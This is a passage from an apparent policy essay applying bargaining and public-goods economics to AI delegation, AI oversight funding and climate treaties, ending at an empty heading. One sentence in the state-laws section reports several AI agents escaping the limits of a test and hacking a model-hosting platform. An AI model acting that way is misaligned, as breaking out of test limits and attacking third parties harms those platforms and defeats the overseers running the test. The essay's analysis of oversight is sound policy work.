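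A pricing rule can make honest reporting the best strategy for both sides. Both report their numbers, and if the café's is higher, the café pays the neighbour's number and the neighbour receives the café's. Neither can get a better price by lying. In the example, however, the café pays 50 and the neighbour receives 60, so somebody else has to contribute the missing 10, and this shortfall always equals the whole gain from the deal.

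In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that a better rule cannot solve this problem. If either side might turn out to value the thing more, and their values are independent, no procedure that lets both sides refuse and uses no outside money can bring about every worthwhile deal. Ellingsen and Paltseva explain that economists added complete information to the conditions of the Coase theorem because of this result.

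The loss can be fairly small. For the café and its neighbour, the best possible procedure misses every deal with a gain below 25. These are 44% of the worthwhile deals, but because they are the least valuable, the procedure still captures 84% of the total possible gain.

A faithful AI doesn't remove this loss, because it serves its principal by hiding how much an outcome is worth to them. It would help if the AI could prove that value. A neighbour who really suffered from noise would gladly prove it, and people who offered no proof would then seem not to mind much. Krier mentions zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Such a proof could show that a price came from the neighbour's stored preferences, but not that the neighbour had described those preferences honestly.

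### Who joins the pact

In the café example, both parties at least want to negotiate. But when a deal also benefits people who haven't signed it, some of them do better by not taking part.

Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that earlier work overlooked part of what "voluntary" means. In their model, people first decide independently whether to take part, and then only those who opt in bargain. Even if the bargaining is perfect, the results for a public good (something everyone can use, whether or not they paid for it) range from fully efficient to extremely inefficient.

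The review game shows how this happens. Human review costs a firm 3 a year, and each firm without it adds 0.1 to every firm's costs. Suppose $m$ of the 100 firms join a pact to keep review, signing is free, and no member can cheat. Compared with a world where no firm keeps review, each member gains $0.1m - 3$ and each outsider gains $0.1m$.

| Firms in the pact | Gain to each member | Gain to each outsider |
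|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 31 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| 32 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 7.0 | no outsiders |

The smallest pact whose members gain by keeping review has 31 firms, and they gain only slightly. A firm outside this pact gains 3.1 but would gain only 0.2 if it joined, so it stays out. No member leaves, because the other 30 would then gain nothing from review and would give it up. The pact therefore stops at 31 firms, although each of the 100 firms would gain 7 if all of them joined.

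Even the small pact may never form, since every firm would rather be one of the 69 outsiders. If all the firms join at random with the same probability, the only probability above zero that gives no firm a reason to change is about 1.5%, so on average only one or two would join.

Dixit and Olson also find that even very small transaction costs prevent the efficient outcome in their model. In the review game, the pact of 31 collapses if taking part costs each firm 0.2, less than 3% of what each would gain from full membership. AI agents could help by making participation almost free, but this would only preserve the pact of 31. The other 69 firms would still have no reason to join.

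These results depend on the pact serving only its members' interests and on firms choosing only once whether to join. When one of the 31 members keeps review, it saves the members 3.1 in total and the outsiders 6.9, but the members weigh only the 3.1 against the cost of 3. Economists have since relaxed the assumption of a single choice, for example in *Voluntary participation in a negotiation on providing public goods and renegotiation opportunities* (2024), and Akira Okada has published a model in which repeated climate negotiations lead to full cooperation.

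Defenders of the Coase theorem can also object that property rights aren't clear if nobody can exclude outsiders from the benefit. Or they can ask why people wouldn't coordinate on the efficient outcome in Dixit and Olson's game.

Ellingsen and Paltseva designed an example to meet both objections. Two families share an island without electricity. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they split the cost of the good cable, each gains 8. But suppose one family refuses and waits, knowing that the other will later sell it access for half its value. The family that buys alone makes 4 with the good cable and 5 with the poor one, so it buys the poor one. The family that waited gains 10, which is more than the 8 it would have gained by sharing the good cable.

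They admit it is debatable to assume that a family that refuses to take part can't make its own offer first. In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen later model contracting and find that two parties always reach an efficient outcome. But when there are more than two parties and they are free to stay away, every stable outcome is inefficient in some situations. Too little of a public good then tends to be provided, because some parties stay away on purpose.

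Paltseva and Ellingsen suggest that giving individuals fewer rights over their own actions may solve the problem. Suppose the law allowed a firm to drop review only with the consent of all the others. The firm would gain 2.9 by dropping it, but the other 99 firms would lose 9.9 in total, so it could not pay them enough to consent. All 100 firms would keep review without needing a pact. In Coase's argument, the starting rights affect only who pays, but here they determine whether firms keep review. Somebody has to make the collective decision of choosing those rights for everyone.

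### Contracts that depend on other signatures

The best answer to the participation problem is a *conditional contract*, which takes effect only if enough others sign it. If a contract to keep review needs all 100 signatures, a firm that refuses causes review to be lost and loses 7 itself, so every firm has a reason to sign. A threshold of 90 would be less fragile, since the contract would still take effect if ten firms refused. The signatories would then still gain 6 each, and the outsiders would gain 9 each. AI agents could draft such contracts, check the signatures and carry out the terms automatically.

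If only 89 firms sign, they could still gain 5.9 each by writing a new contract for 89, so a firm that expects this has no reason to be the ninetieth. The easier bargaining is, the easier it is to write the second contract, which weakens the threat behind the first. The threat works only if the firms can bind themselves not to try again, but a holdout with the same technology could publicly bind itself never to sign.

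### Rulers who can't bind themselves and people who can't bargain

Contracts need someone to enforce them, which is a problem when one party is the enforcer. Krier discusses this as the *political Coase theorem* problem, a term from the economist Daron Acemoglu. People with political power can't credibly promise not to misuse it later, because nobody above them can enforce the promise.

In the town where ten owners hold all the machines, the other 90 people live on a dividend of 15 each. The 90 could vote for a larger dividend at any time, which worries the owners, so the owners offer to pay them 20 each a year forever if they give up the vote. Both sides might like this deal if they could rely on it. But once the 90 have no vote, nothing makes the owners keep paying. Faithful AI advisers would warn the 90 about this, and the 90 would be right to refuse.

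Krier hopes that public records of deals would discourage rulers from breaking them, and that automated audits would make corruption easier to spot. This should help where courts and voters can still act on what they learn, but less once they have lost that power. The 90 might then be able to prove that the owners broke their promise but have no way to enforce it. An AI that protected the dividend against the owners' wishes could solve the problem, but it wouldn't be faithful to the owners, and both sides would have to agree to give up control of it.

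People who don't exist yet can't take part in a bargain. A factory and its neighbours might agree to bury toxic waste that will start leaking in eighty years. Both sides gain, and their agents may have negotiated perfectly. The town could appoint an AI to speak for future residents, but people alive today would have to write its instructions and set its budget.

### Whether smarter agents cooperate better

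Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, argues that faithful AI representatives would resolve most worries about gradual disempowerment. If everyone had one early enough, people could invest as well as anyone else and would notice when shareholders were losing control of a company or voters were losing control of a democracy. Greenblatt would require AI companies to let outsiders customize their models, so that many providers could compete to offer the most loyal representative. He still thinks power could become much more concentrated.

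One commenter on Greenblatt's essay argues that until AI is very capable, big organizations with skilled staff will use it better than ordinary people do, and that by the time skill no longer matters, ordinary people may already have lost their power. The commenter also asks what a representative could do for a worker who has been replaced by robots and has nothing to offer. This is a serious objection, since bargaining helps people in proportion to what they can offer. Another commenter replies that the powerful are not a single bloc, and that their rivalries could give weaker groups some protection.

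Kulveit's co-author Duvenaud accepts that faithful AI agents will at some point start working on the problem for the people they represent. He doubts this would be enough, because even perfectly faithful agents might fail to solve important collective action problems. He isn't certain, and says this depends on whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together.

His first example is a group of local states in an arms race, each with a superb AI diplomat. The states might agree to stop, but the diplomats might also compete to lock in their demands. The less sophisticated diplomats might reject a complicated power-sharing deal for fear that it would eventually leave their side powerless.

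Suppose there are only two states, and peace would save them a combined 20 a year. If each irrevocably demands 12, the total is 24 and the race continues. If one state sees the other's commitment before making its own, however, it does best to accept the remaining 8. Smarter diplomats would avoid a deadlock if they could see each other's commitments, but each would also have a reason to commit first. Paltseva and Ellingsen's result for two parties is encouraging, but it concerns contracts, and the states have no court to enforce one. AI that could reliably monitor weapons might partly make up for the lack of a court by exposing cheating early.

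Duvenaud's other example is a population of monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a city of humans. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely work for them, but other people and organizations in the city pursue their own growth. The representatives can't always make as much money as humans who serve only themselves, so the monkeys gradually lose influence. Companies and the government bid for the forest or tax it. Even monkeys with investments eventually have to sell their land, and then they go bankrupt paying rent.

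A monkey that owned its part of the forest could refuse even high bids, but a tax could force it to sell. If its land rises in value from 100 to 1,000 and the tax is 3% a year, the monkey owes 30 a year, and with an income of only 20 it has to sell. The example therefore depends heavily on a government that the monkeys don't control. The monkeys also never owned the city, whereas people own companies and vote before they hand anything over to AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the argument for economic disempowerment unconvincing as stated. The example is more convincing for people who own little and whose votes have little influence, since their position is already closer to the monkeys'.

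More intelligence helps when people overlook a good deal or can't work out its terms. But the outsiders in the review game stay out because they understand their position. Smarter firms would do better only if they also had better ways to commit themselves, and a firm could also use them to commit to refusing. The AI sellers in Anthropic's pricing game cooperated easily, but there were at most eight of them.

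Experiments with larger groups and with representatives of unequal ability could show which effect is stronger. Kulveit writes that his research group tried to study how different AIs bargain and find compromises, but had to cut the work to almost nothing for lack of funding.

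## Oversight of AI as a public good

People have to know what AI is doing to their society before they can bargain or vote about it. The fourth bridge premise assumes that they can find this out and then act on it together. Finding out takes more than each faithful AI reporting honestly to its principal, because a bank's AI reports only on that bank's loans. If a hundred banks start refusing the same kind of borrower in the same week, no single report will show the pattern. Somebody has to collect the reports, check them and add them up.

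*Collective oversight capacity* is a society's ability to learn what its AI systems are doing in total and to judge the results. It has five main parts:

- **Independent evaluation.** People outside a company test what its systems can do and where they fail.
- **Incident reporting.** Those who see something go wrong tell others who might have the same problem.
- **Audits.** Outsiders check whether a company does what it has promised.
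- **Public statistics on delegation.** Someone counts which decisions people have handed to AI and how often a human still reviews them.
- **People able to judge AI work.** Engineers, doctors and accountants can tell a sound result from a plausible mistake.

These parts do the sensing in a society's control loop. Chin and colleagues list several ways sensing can fail, including bias, too little detail and indicators that lag behind events.

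Statistics on delegation are perhaps the least developed part of AI oversight. Surveys can show whether firms use AI, but they reveal little about which decisions people no longer look at. Some of the most detailed figures come from an AI company. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude to find those that could distort a user's beliefs or in which users handed over moral judgments and personal decisions. Some users had Claude write all their romantic messages, including the emojis, and tell them what time to send them. Severe risk of distorted beliefs was the most common severe problem, appearing in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Among conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe problems seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the reasons are unclear.

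Two of the study's four authors worked at Anthropic, and outsiders could hardly have done it without the company's data. The study also covers only one company's consumer product, so it can't show how much firms and governments have delegated to AI.

### Why each company leaves it to the others

Published test results are a public good because reading them doesn't use them up. Budd (2026), a US senator, asked the White House to let government testers keep publishing, arguing that open findings help future researchers and "the entire research ecosystem".

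The economist Paul Samuelson worked out in 1954 how much of a public good is worth buying. With bread, each customer compares their own benefit with the price. With a public good, everyone uses the same unit, so their benefits add up. Society should keep buying until the benefit of one more unit, summed over all $n$ people or companies, equals its cost:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} MB_i(G) = MC(G).$$

Here $G$ is the amount of the good, $MB_i$ is what one more unit is worth to party $i$, and $MC$ is what that unit costs.

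Suppose 1,000 companies deploy AI, and a public audit programme would cost $50 million a year. The programme would save each company $200,000, perhaps by finding faults in systems they all use. The total gain is $200 million, four times the cost, but no company would spend $50 million to gain $200,000. If they split the bill evenly, each would pay $50,000 and come out $150,000 ahead. But a company that refuses to pay would still save the full $200,000 if the others funded the programme.

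The shortfall looks even worse if the programme can be any size. Suppose quadrupling the budget doubles each company's gain. By Samuelson's condition, the best budget is then $200 million, the point at which one more dollar of auditing gives the companies a combined gain of one dollar. A company that considers only its own gain would stop contributing once total contributions reached $200.

A government could solve this by charging every company $50,000, but it would need to know whether the programme is worth having. Companies would understate their benefit if reporting a larger one raised their charge, or exaggerate it if others were paying.

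### Sums, weakest links and best shots

The audit example assumes that contributions add up, but the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that they often don't. He imagined an island where each landowner builds the sea wall along their own land. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so whoever built that stretch determines how safe the island is. In another example, several anti-missile batteries fire at an incoming missile, and one hit is enough, so only the best shot matters.

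If three developers put efforts of 2, 5 and 9 into oversight, the supply is therefore 16 when the sum counts, 2 when the weakest counts and 9 when the best counts. The parts of oversight divide up roughly like this:

| Part of oversight | What counts | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public statistics on delegation | Sum | Each firm that reports fills in more of the picture |
| People able to judge AI work | Sum | Each expert can check some more of the work |
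| Incident reporting | Weakest | A flaw that one developer hides can surprise all the others |
| Audits | Weakest | One unaudited company can release a dangerous system |
| Independent evaluation | Best | One good published test can serve everybody |

The fit isn't perfect. Designing a test is a best-shot problem, for example, but running it on every new model is closer to a weakest-link one.

Some public goods depend only on the best single contribution, so one willing supplier can be enough. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale AI published DualChem, a test to help government agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. The UK's AI Security Institute gives away its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use and build on. Other countries don't need to pay for the same work again, but they may all wait for someone else to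 do it first.

Free riding is less of a problem when everyone's protection depends on the weakest contribution, at least among equals. If every other landowner builds a wall three metres high, an owner who stops at two metres floods their own land too. The remaining problem resembles a coordination failure, which faithful AI advisers could probably fix. But developers aren't equals, and one that is short of money, or would suffer little from an accident, can leave everyone exposed however much careful developers spend on their own audits. The careful developers would do better to pay for the careless one's audit or ask for a law that sets a minimum standard.

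### Where the experts come from

People usually learn to spot bad accounting by doing accounts. Employers have paid for most of this training, and AI changes their incentive to keep paying for it.

Suppose training a junior accountant costs a firm $60,000 in wages and senior colleagues' time. Before AI, the junior did routine work worth $50,000, so the firm's net cost was $10,000. A trained accountant who can judge AI work is worth $150,000, but accountants change jobs, so only $30,000 of that value goes to the firm that trained them. The rest goes to other firms, and to the regulators and courts that rely on sound accounts. Before AI, the firm still came out $20,000 ahead, so it took on juniors.

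Then AI starts doing the routine work for almost nothing. The firm now bears the full $60,000 and loses $30,000 on each junior, so it stops hiring them. Each junior would still bring a net gain of $90,000 to society as a whole. Experts got their training as a by-product of routine work, so that training ends when people stop doing the work, even though nobody has decided that society needs fewer experts.

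The loss of expertise is hard to notice at first. If careers last thirty years and nobody new joins the field, two-thirds of the experts will still be working after a decade. By the time a shortage is obvious, many of the people who could have trained replacements will have retired.

One objection comes from the economist Gary Becker, who argued in the 1960s that trainees pay for general skills by accepting low wages, because they can take the skills to their next employer. A junior might accept $30,000 less, and the firm would break even. This should help where expertise leads to higher pay later, but less where the benefit goes to the public. Young people also may not want to pay for a skill that AI could make worthless before they have used it.

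Some evidence suggests that employers are taking on fewer juniors. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used US payroll records and found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The comparison allowed for shocks that hit whole firms, so struggling companies don't fully explain the result. But *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in eleven Danish occupations. Its data end in 2024, before AI agents could do much of a junior's job.

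Two studies also provide some evidence about skills themselves. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies performed without the AI, the doctors found at least one such growth 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized experiment in which 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without.

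People can lose a skill without losing control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS, but make an exception for skills that people need to perceive the world accurately. The ability to judge AI work is such a skill, because without it people can't tell whether the AI that replaced their own skills is still working.

### Who pays for oversight now

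The best-known public supplier of AI oversight is the UK's AI Security Institute, which has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before their release. It has also put more than £15 million into research grants. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, reported that the institute's tests had found many vulnerabilities in companies' models. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (October 2026) announced another £120 million for the institute, over an unspecified period, and £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs. The jobs research could help fill the gap in public statistics.

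Its US counterpart is much smaller. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, receives $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a request to Congress by CAISSI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to raise the center's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* coverage page.

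For comparison, one developer, Anthropic, had operating expenses of $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), or almost $8 million an hour.

| Yearly budget | Amount | Time Anthropic takes to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI now | $10 million | 1¼ hours |
| CAISSI under the 2027 request | $28 million | 3½ hours |
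| UK institute, before the October increase | £66 million (about $89 million) | 11 hours |
| CAISSI at Obernolte's figure | $100 million | 12½ hours |

The comparison exaggerates the mismatch, since Anthropic's expenses include the computers that serve its customers, and a food inspector doesn't need a restaurant's budget. But testers have to compete with developers for some of the same scarce people and machines. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Wallich, who helped develop AI training for over 400 British civil servants, says public bodies' safety staff and investment aren't growing as fast as private AI development.

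Public oversight faces difficulties besides money. ABC News reports that officials at CAISSI were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials. Critics fear that the center will soften or withhold its findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money. ABC News also reports that the center has stopped publishing its research, which seems too sweeping because NIST lists an item on a Chinese model released in August 2026 and a draft guide open for comment until February 2027. Still, Congress has asked why reports on the safety of certain systems stopped appearing. In August, the White House also completed a voluntary framework for testing models, but it had not released the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

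A larger budget doesn't guarantee openness either. The House of Commons' Business and Trade Committee complained that the UK institute took almost two months to answer a meeting request. Faithful AI would do little to change this, because if a government controls the testers, their AI will report accurately to the government, and voters will learn only what the government chooses to publish.

### What state laws make developers reveal

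Three US states have passed laws so that oversight of large AI developers doesn't depend entirely on goodwill. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

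Minimum duties suit incident reporting and audits, where the weakest participant matters most. Speed also matters, as an event in July 2026 shows. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the House of Commons science committee, describes how several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The committee was still asking the minister for an update in September. New York's rule would require a developer to report such an event within three days if it counted as critical. But a $1 million fine is small for a company like Anthropic, which spends that much in under eight minutes, so the law probably relies more on reputation than on the fine.

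The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI companies' safety claims still rely entirely on their own evaluations or on vendors they choose. A vendor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The paper proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators and help fund them.

Even well-enforced reporting would miss much of what collective control requires. Incident reports cover things that went wrong with a system, but when a hundred firms stop reviewing loan decisions and each AI does exactly what its firm asked, there may be no incident to report. Reporting duties also fall on large developers, although the banks, hospitals and ministries that use their systems make many of the decisions about what to delegate.

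### Could private oversight be enough?

Developers have their own reasons to supply safety, since accidents drive away customers and lead to lawsuits. Large firms have the strongest reasons. A company that would gain $60 million from the audit programme would pay the whole $50 million, and the other 999 would benefit for free. Some companies have also taken on wider duties. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects. ABC News reports that OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support.

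These incentives should help companies catch faults that customers notice and dislike, but may do little about changes that customers enjoy. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave more thumbs-up ratings than usual to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or taking decisions away from them. Companies that follow customer satisfaction would have little reason to look for this problem, and a private report on it might never become public.

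Insurers and large buyers could also fund audits as a *club*, sharing the results only with members who pay. This is a serious option for risks that lead to insurance claims. In the audit example, an insurer that covered 250 of the companies and could recover their full gains through premiums would break even on the $50 million. With 400 companies, it would make $30 million. Fire insurers did something similar in the 1890s, when they supported the testing of electrical equipment at Underwriters Laboratories.

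This arrangement has two weaknesses. First, if the club keeps its results secret, the 600 companies outside it lose gains worth $120 million, even though letting them read the results would cost almost nothing. Second, insurers look for losses they might have to cover. Nobody files a claim over voters having less influence than they had ten years ago, so an insurer has no reason to measure that decline.

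AI may also make checking much cheaper, which could reduce the need for collective funding. Even if it cut the cost of the audit programme from $50 million to $5 million, though, the programme would still cost 25 times what any one company gained. A company would pay for it alone only if the cost fell to $200,000, a drop of 99.6%. That could happen for some kinds of checking, such as searching code for known faults. But AI will also produce far more work to check, and the UK institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

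Public overseers may gain more. A regulator with 100 staff and faithful AI could examine millions of decisions without worrying that the AI secretly served the companies it was inspecting. But the regulator's AI can examine only the records it can get, and a bank's faithful AI will not hand over the bank's records unless the bank agrees or the law requires it.

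## Climate change as a precedent

Good information doesn't guarantee control either. Scientists have measured the carbon dioxide (CO2) in the air continuously since 1958, and in 1992 governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change to prevent dangerous human interference with the climate. Every power station, ship and steelworks has an owner who can switch it off, and none of these machines has goals of its own. Climate change is therefore one of the closest precedents for the stipulated case, because machines that people control individually together produce a result that almost no government says it wants.

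### Who bears the damage from a tonne

The *social cost of carbon* is the money value of all the present and future damage from emitting one more tonne of CO2. The US Environmental Protection Agency put it at $190 per tonne in 2023, which we can round to $200. The United States bears about 12% of the world's damage, according to a 2018 study by Katharine Ricke and colleagues, reported in Inside Climate News' *Climate Change Will Cost U.S. More in Economic Damage Than Any Other*. A tonne emitted in the United States therefore costs Americans $24 and everyone else $176. If a factory there spends $50 to avoid emitting that tonne, the world gains $150, but the United States loses $26. A country that bears 1% of the damage has a selfish reason to spend at most $2 to avoid a tonne.

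Suppose every country taxed its emissions at the damage they do to that country alone. If country $c$ produces a share $e_c$ of the world's emissions and bears a share $d_c$ of the damage, polluters would pay for this fraction of the total harm:

$$\sum_c e_c d_c.$$

Ricke and colleagues estimated it at about 5%, according to the sustainability platform illuminem. At that rate, the average tonne would cost its emitter $10 instead of $200.

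Governments sometimes count only the damage that emissions do within their own borders. *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon* (Agarwala and Tol, 2026) describes how the first Trump administration cut the official US social cost of carbon from $43 to $3–5 a tonne by leaving out damage abroad and discounting future damage more heavily. The second Trump administration has told agencies to ignore the social cost of carbon unless a statute requires them to use it.

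Ricke drew a more hopeful lesson. In UC San Diego's *New Research Forecasts U.S. Among Top Nations to Suffer Economic Damage*, she calls it "a total myth" that other countries would be the main beneficiaries of emission cuts. Taken literally, her claim is hard to reconcile with the 12%. But she is right that large economies have a lot to lose, and $24 a tonne is enough to justify many cuts that a small country wouldn't make for its own benefit.

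Researchers disagree much more about the size of the damage than about how it is divided between countries. Agarwala and Tol put the global damage at only $7 per tonne of carbon, or about $2 per tonne of CO2. This is low compared with other estimates, as they acknowledge, mainly because they assume that economic growth makes countries less vulnerable. If they are right, the world loses fairly little when countries fail to cooperate. But they also find that most of the damage from a country's emissions falls abroad, so each country would still cut its emissions too little.

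It is also unclear who should pay whom. Agarwala and Tol count current emissions and conclude that middle-income countries with carbon-intensive economies owe compensation to both poorer and richer countries. According to Impakter's *The Social Cost of Carbon*, a study led by Marshall Burke instead counts emissions from 1990 to 2020 and finds that the United States caused the most damage, about $10.2 trillion. Better measurement can't settle which years should count, and a faithful AI adviser would presumably argue for whichever method favoured the government it served.

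### The record since 1992

In 1992 the world emitted about 22.5 billion tonnes of CO2 from fossil fuels. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects 38.2 billion tonnes for 2026, about 70% more. The planet is now roughly 1.4°C warmer than before industrialization.

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments promised to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) now considers it impossible to stay under 1.5°C. On the best path left, warming would peak at 1.7–1.8°C and return to 1.5°C by 2100, with about an even chance of success. Governments' pledges fall short of that path and of an easier one that peaks at about 1.9°C, according to the summary of UNEP's October 2026 report, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

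| Cut in greenhouse gases from 2025 levels | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Pledged, if countries keep every promise | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Needed to stay below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| Needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100 | 18% | 45% |

Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports that warming would reach 2.6°C by 2100 if countries kept their climate pledges and 2.8°C under current policies. Under the pledges, yearly emissions in 2035 would be 6 billion tonnes too high for the 2°C path and 16 billion too high for the 1.5°C path. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others added 7.2 billion.

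The record is much better than it could have been. When governments signed the Paris Agreement, the world was heading for around 4°C of warming, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Total CO2 emissions grew by 0.3% a year in the past decade, down from 1.7% a year in the decade before. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026) reports that 40 economies significantly cut their fossil emissions over the past decade while growing, up from 22 in the previous decade.

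Much of this comes from cheaper technology. Electricity from new large solar plants cost about 90% less in 2023 than in 2010. German subsidies created early demand and Chinese manufacturers scaled up production, largely because of national industrial policy, and then everyone could buy the cheap panels. Cheap solar technology is therefore a best-shot public good. It also makes cutting emissions worthwhile for countries that care only about themselves, so it works even if no treaty holds.

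It is hard to say how much of the progress anyone steered. Projected warming under current policies fell from 3.1°C to 2.8°C between UNEP's 2024 and 2025 reports, but the *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of the improvement to changes in method. Projected warming under countries' pledges rose from 2.3–2.5°C in that report to 2.6°C a year later. Fossil emissions will probably fall by 0.4% in 2026, partly because the Iran conflict has disrupted oil supplies. Shocks also caused the sharp earlier falls of 3.3% when the Soviet Union dissolved, 1.5% in the financial crisis and 5.7% in the pandemic. Emissions started rising again after each one.

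### Why climate treaties stay small or shallow

The economist Scott Barrett asked in 1994 which environmental treaties could survive without a world government to enforce them. Such a treaty has to be *self-enforcing*, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

A simple version of his model has 100 identical countries. Each unit of emissions cut is worth 1 to every country, and cutting $q$ units costs a country $q^2/2$. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit, because any further cut would cost it more than it gains. Each member of a treaty with $k$ countries also counts the benefit to the other members, so it cuts $k$ units.

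If one member leaves, it goes back to cutting 1 unit, and the remaining members each cut 1 unit less. The leaver saves $(k^2-1)/2$ in costs and loses $2(k-1)$ in benefits.

| Members | Saved by leaving | Lost by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 6 |
| 10 | 49.5 | 18 |
| 100 | 4,999.5 | 198 |

So no treaty with more than three members lasts. If all 100 countries cooperated, each would get a net benefit of 5,000. Without a treaty, each would get 99.5, and a treaty of three would raise the average only to about 105. The same temptation keeps firms out of the review pact.

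With other assumptions about costs and benefits, Barrett found that large treaties can be stable, but mainly when they achieve little more than countries would have achieved without them. In later work he showed that negotiators can attract more members by asking less of each. The two main climate treaties fit this pattern. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets, but only for richer countries, and the United States never ratified it. Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement, which lets each set its own pledge and imposes no penalty for missing it.

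Real governments are somewhat more generous than those in Barrett's model. Agarwala and Tol point out that the European Union prices carbon far above their estimates of the damage it does to any single country, with no visible effect on economic growth. This may be because voters care about people abroad and governments care about their reputation. But it hasn't been enough to close the gaps UNEP reports.

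In 2015, William Nordhaus proposed changing countries' incentives through a *climate club*, whose members would all adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a small tariff on everything they import from non-members. Suppose a country saves $10 billion a year by staying out, but sells the club $400 billion of goods a year. A 3% tariff would cost the country $12 billion if its exporters bore all of it, so it would do better to join. In Nordhaus's simulations, small tariffs held a large club together at moderate carbon prices but not at high ones.

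Some countries have to start the climate club, and it must be large enough for its tariffs to hurt outsiders, who may retaliate with tariffs of their own. The European Union's carbon border charge is a milder version of the idea, since it covers only some goods, such as steel and cement, and depends on the carbon emitted in making them.

### Why the ozone treaty worked

The Montreal Protocol on CFCs avoided Barrett's trap. Every UN member state has ratified it, and countries have phased out nearly all the chemicals it covers. This was easier than cutting carbon emissions for several reasons.

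Few companies made CFCs. The American company DuPont had about a quarter of the world market, and it could develop and sell the substitutes. Households could then buy a new refrigerator without changing how they lived. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits, even if no other country did the same. The country had no comparable reason to cut carbon emissions on its own.

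The treaty also gave reluctant countries reasons to join. Members could not trade CFCs with countries that stayed out, so each new member made staying out more expensive. Barrett argues that this turned a free-rider problem into a coordination problem, in which each country wants to join once enough others have. A fund set up in 1990 paid poorer countries' extra costs, and the treaty gave them more time to comply.

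The treaty's contribution to this success is disputed. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that countries' early cuts were roughly what they would have made out of self-interest anyway. That explanation fits poorer countries less well, since they had less to gain and many joined only after the fund existed. The safest reading is that the largest producers acted out of self-interest, and that trade measures and money brought in most of the rest.

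Handing decisions to AI shares some features with each problem:

| | CFCs | Greenhouse gases | Delegation to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has to change** | A few chemical companies | Almost everyone | A few developers and millions of users |
| **Alternative** | Substitute chemicals | Cheap for electricity, harder for steel or flying | People doing or checking the work, often more slowly |
| **Reward for acting alone** | Large for rich countries | Small share of the benefit | Depends on who bears the harm |
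| **Leverage over outsiders** | Trade in CFCs | Tariffs | Advanced chips, which few companies can make |
| **Measurement** | Good | Good | Poor |

The small number of AI developers and chip makers gives governments a means of control that they never had over carbon emissions. It would help most with rules about what developers may build or release, and less with a bank that buys a permitted system and stops reviewing its loans.

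### Testing the comparison with AI

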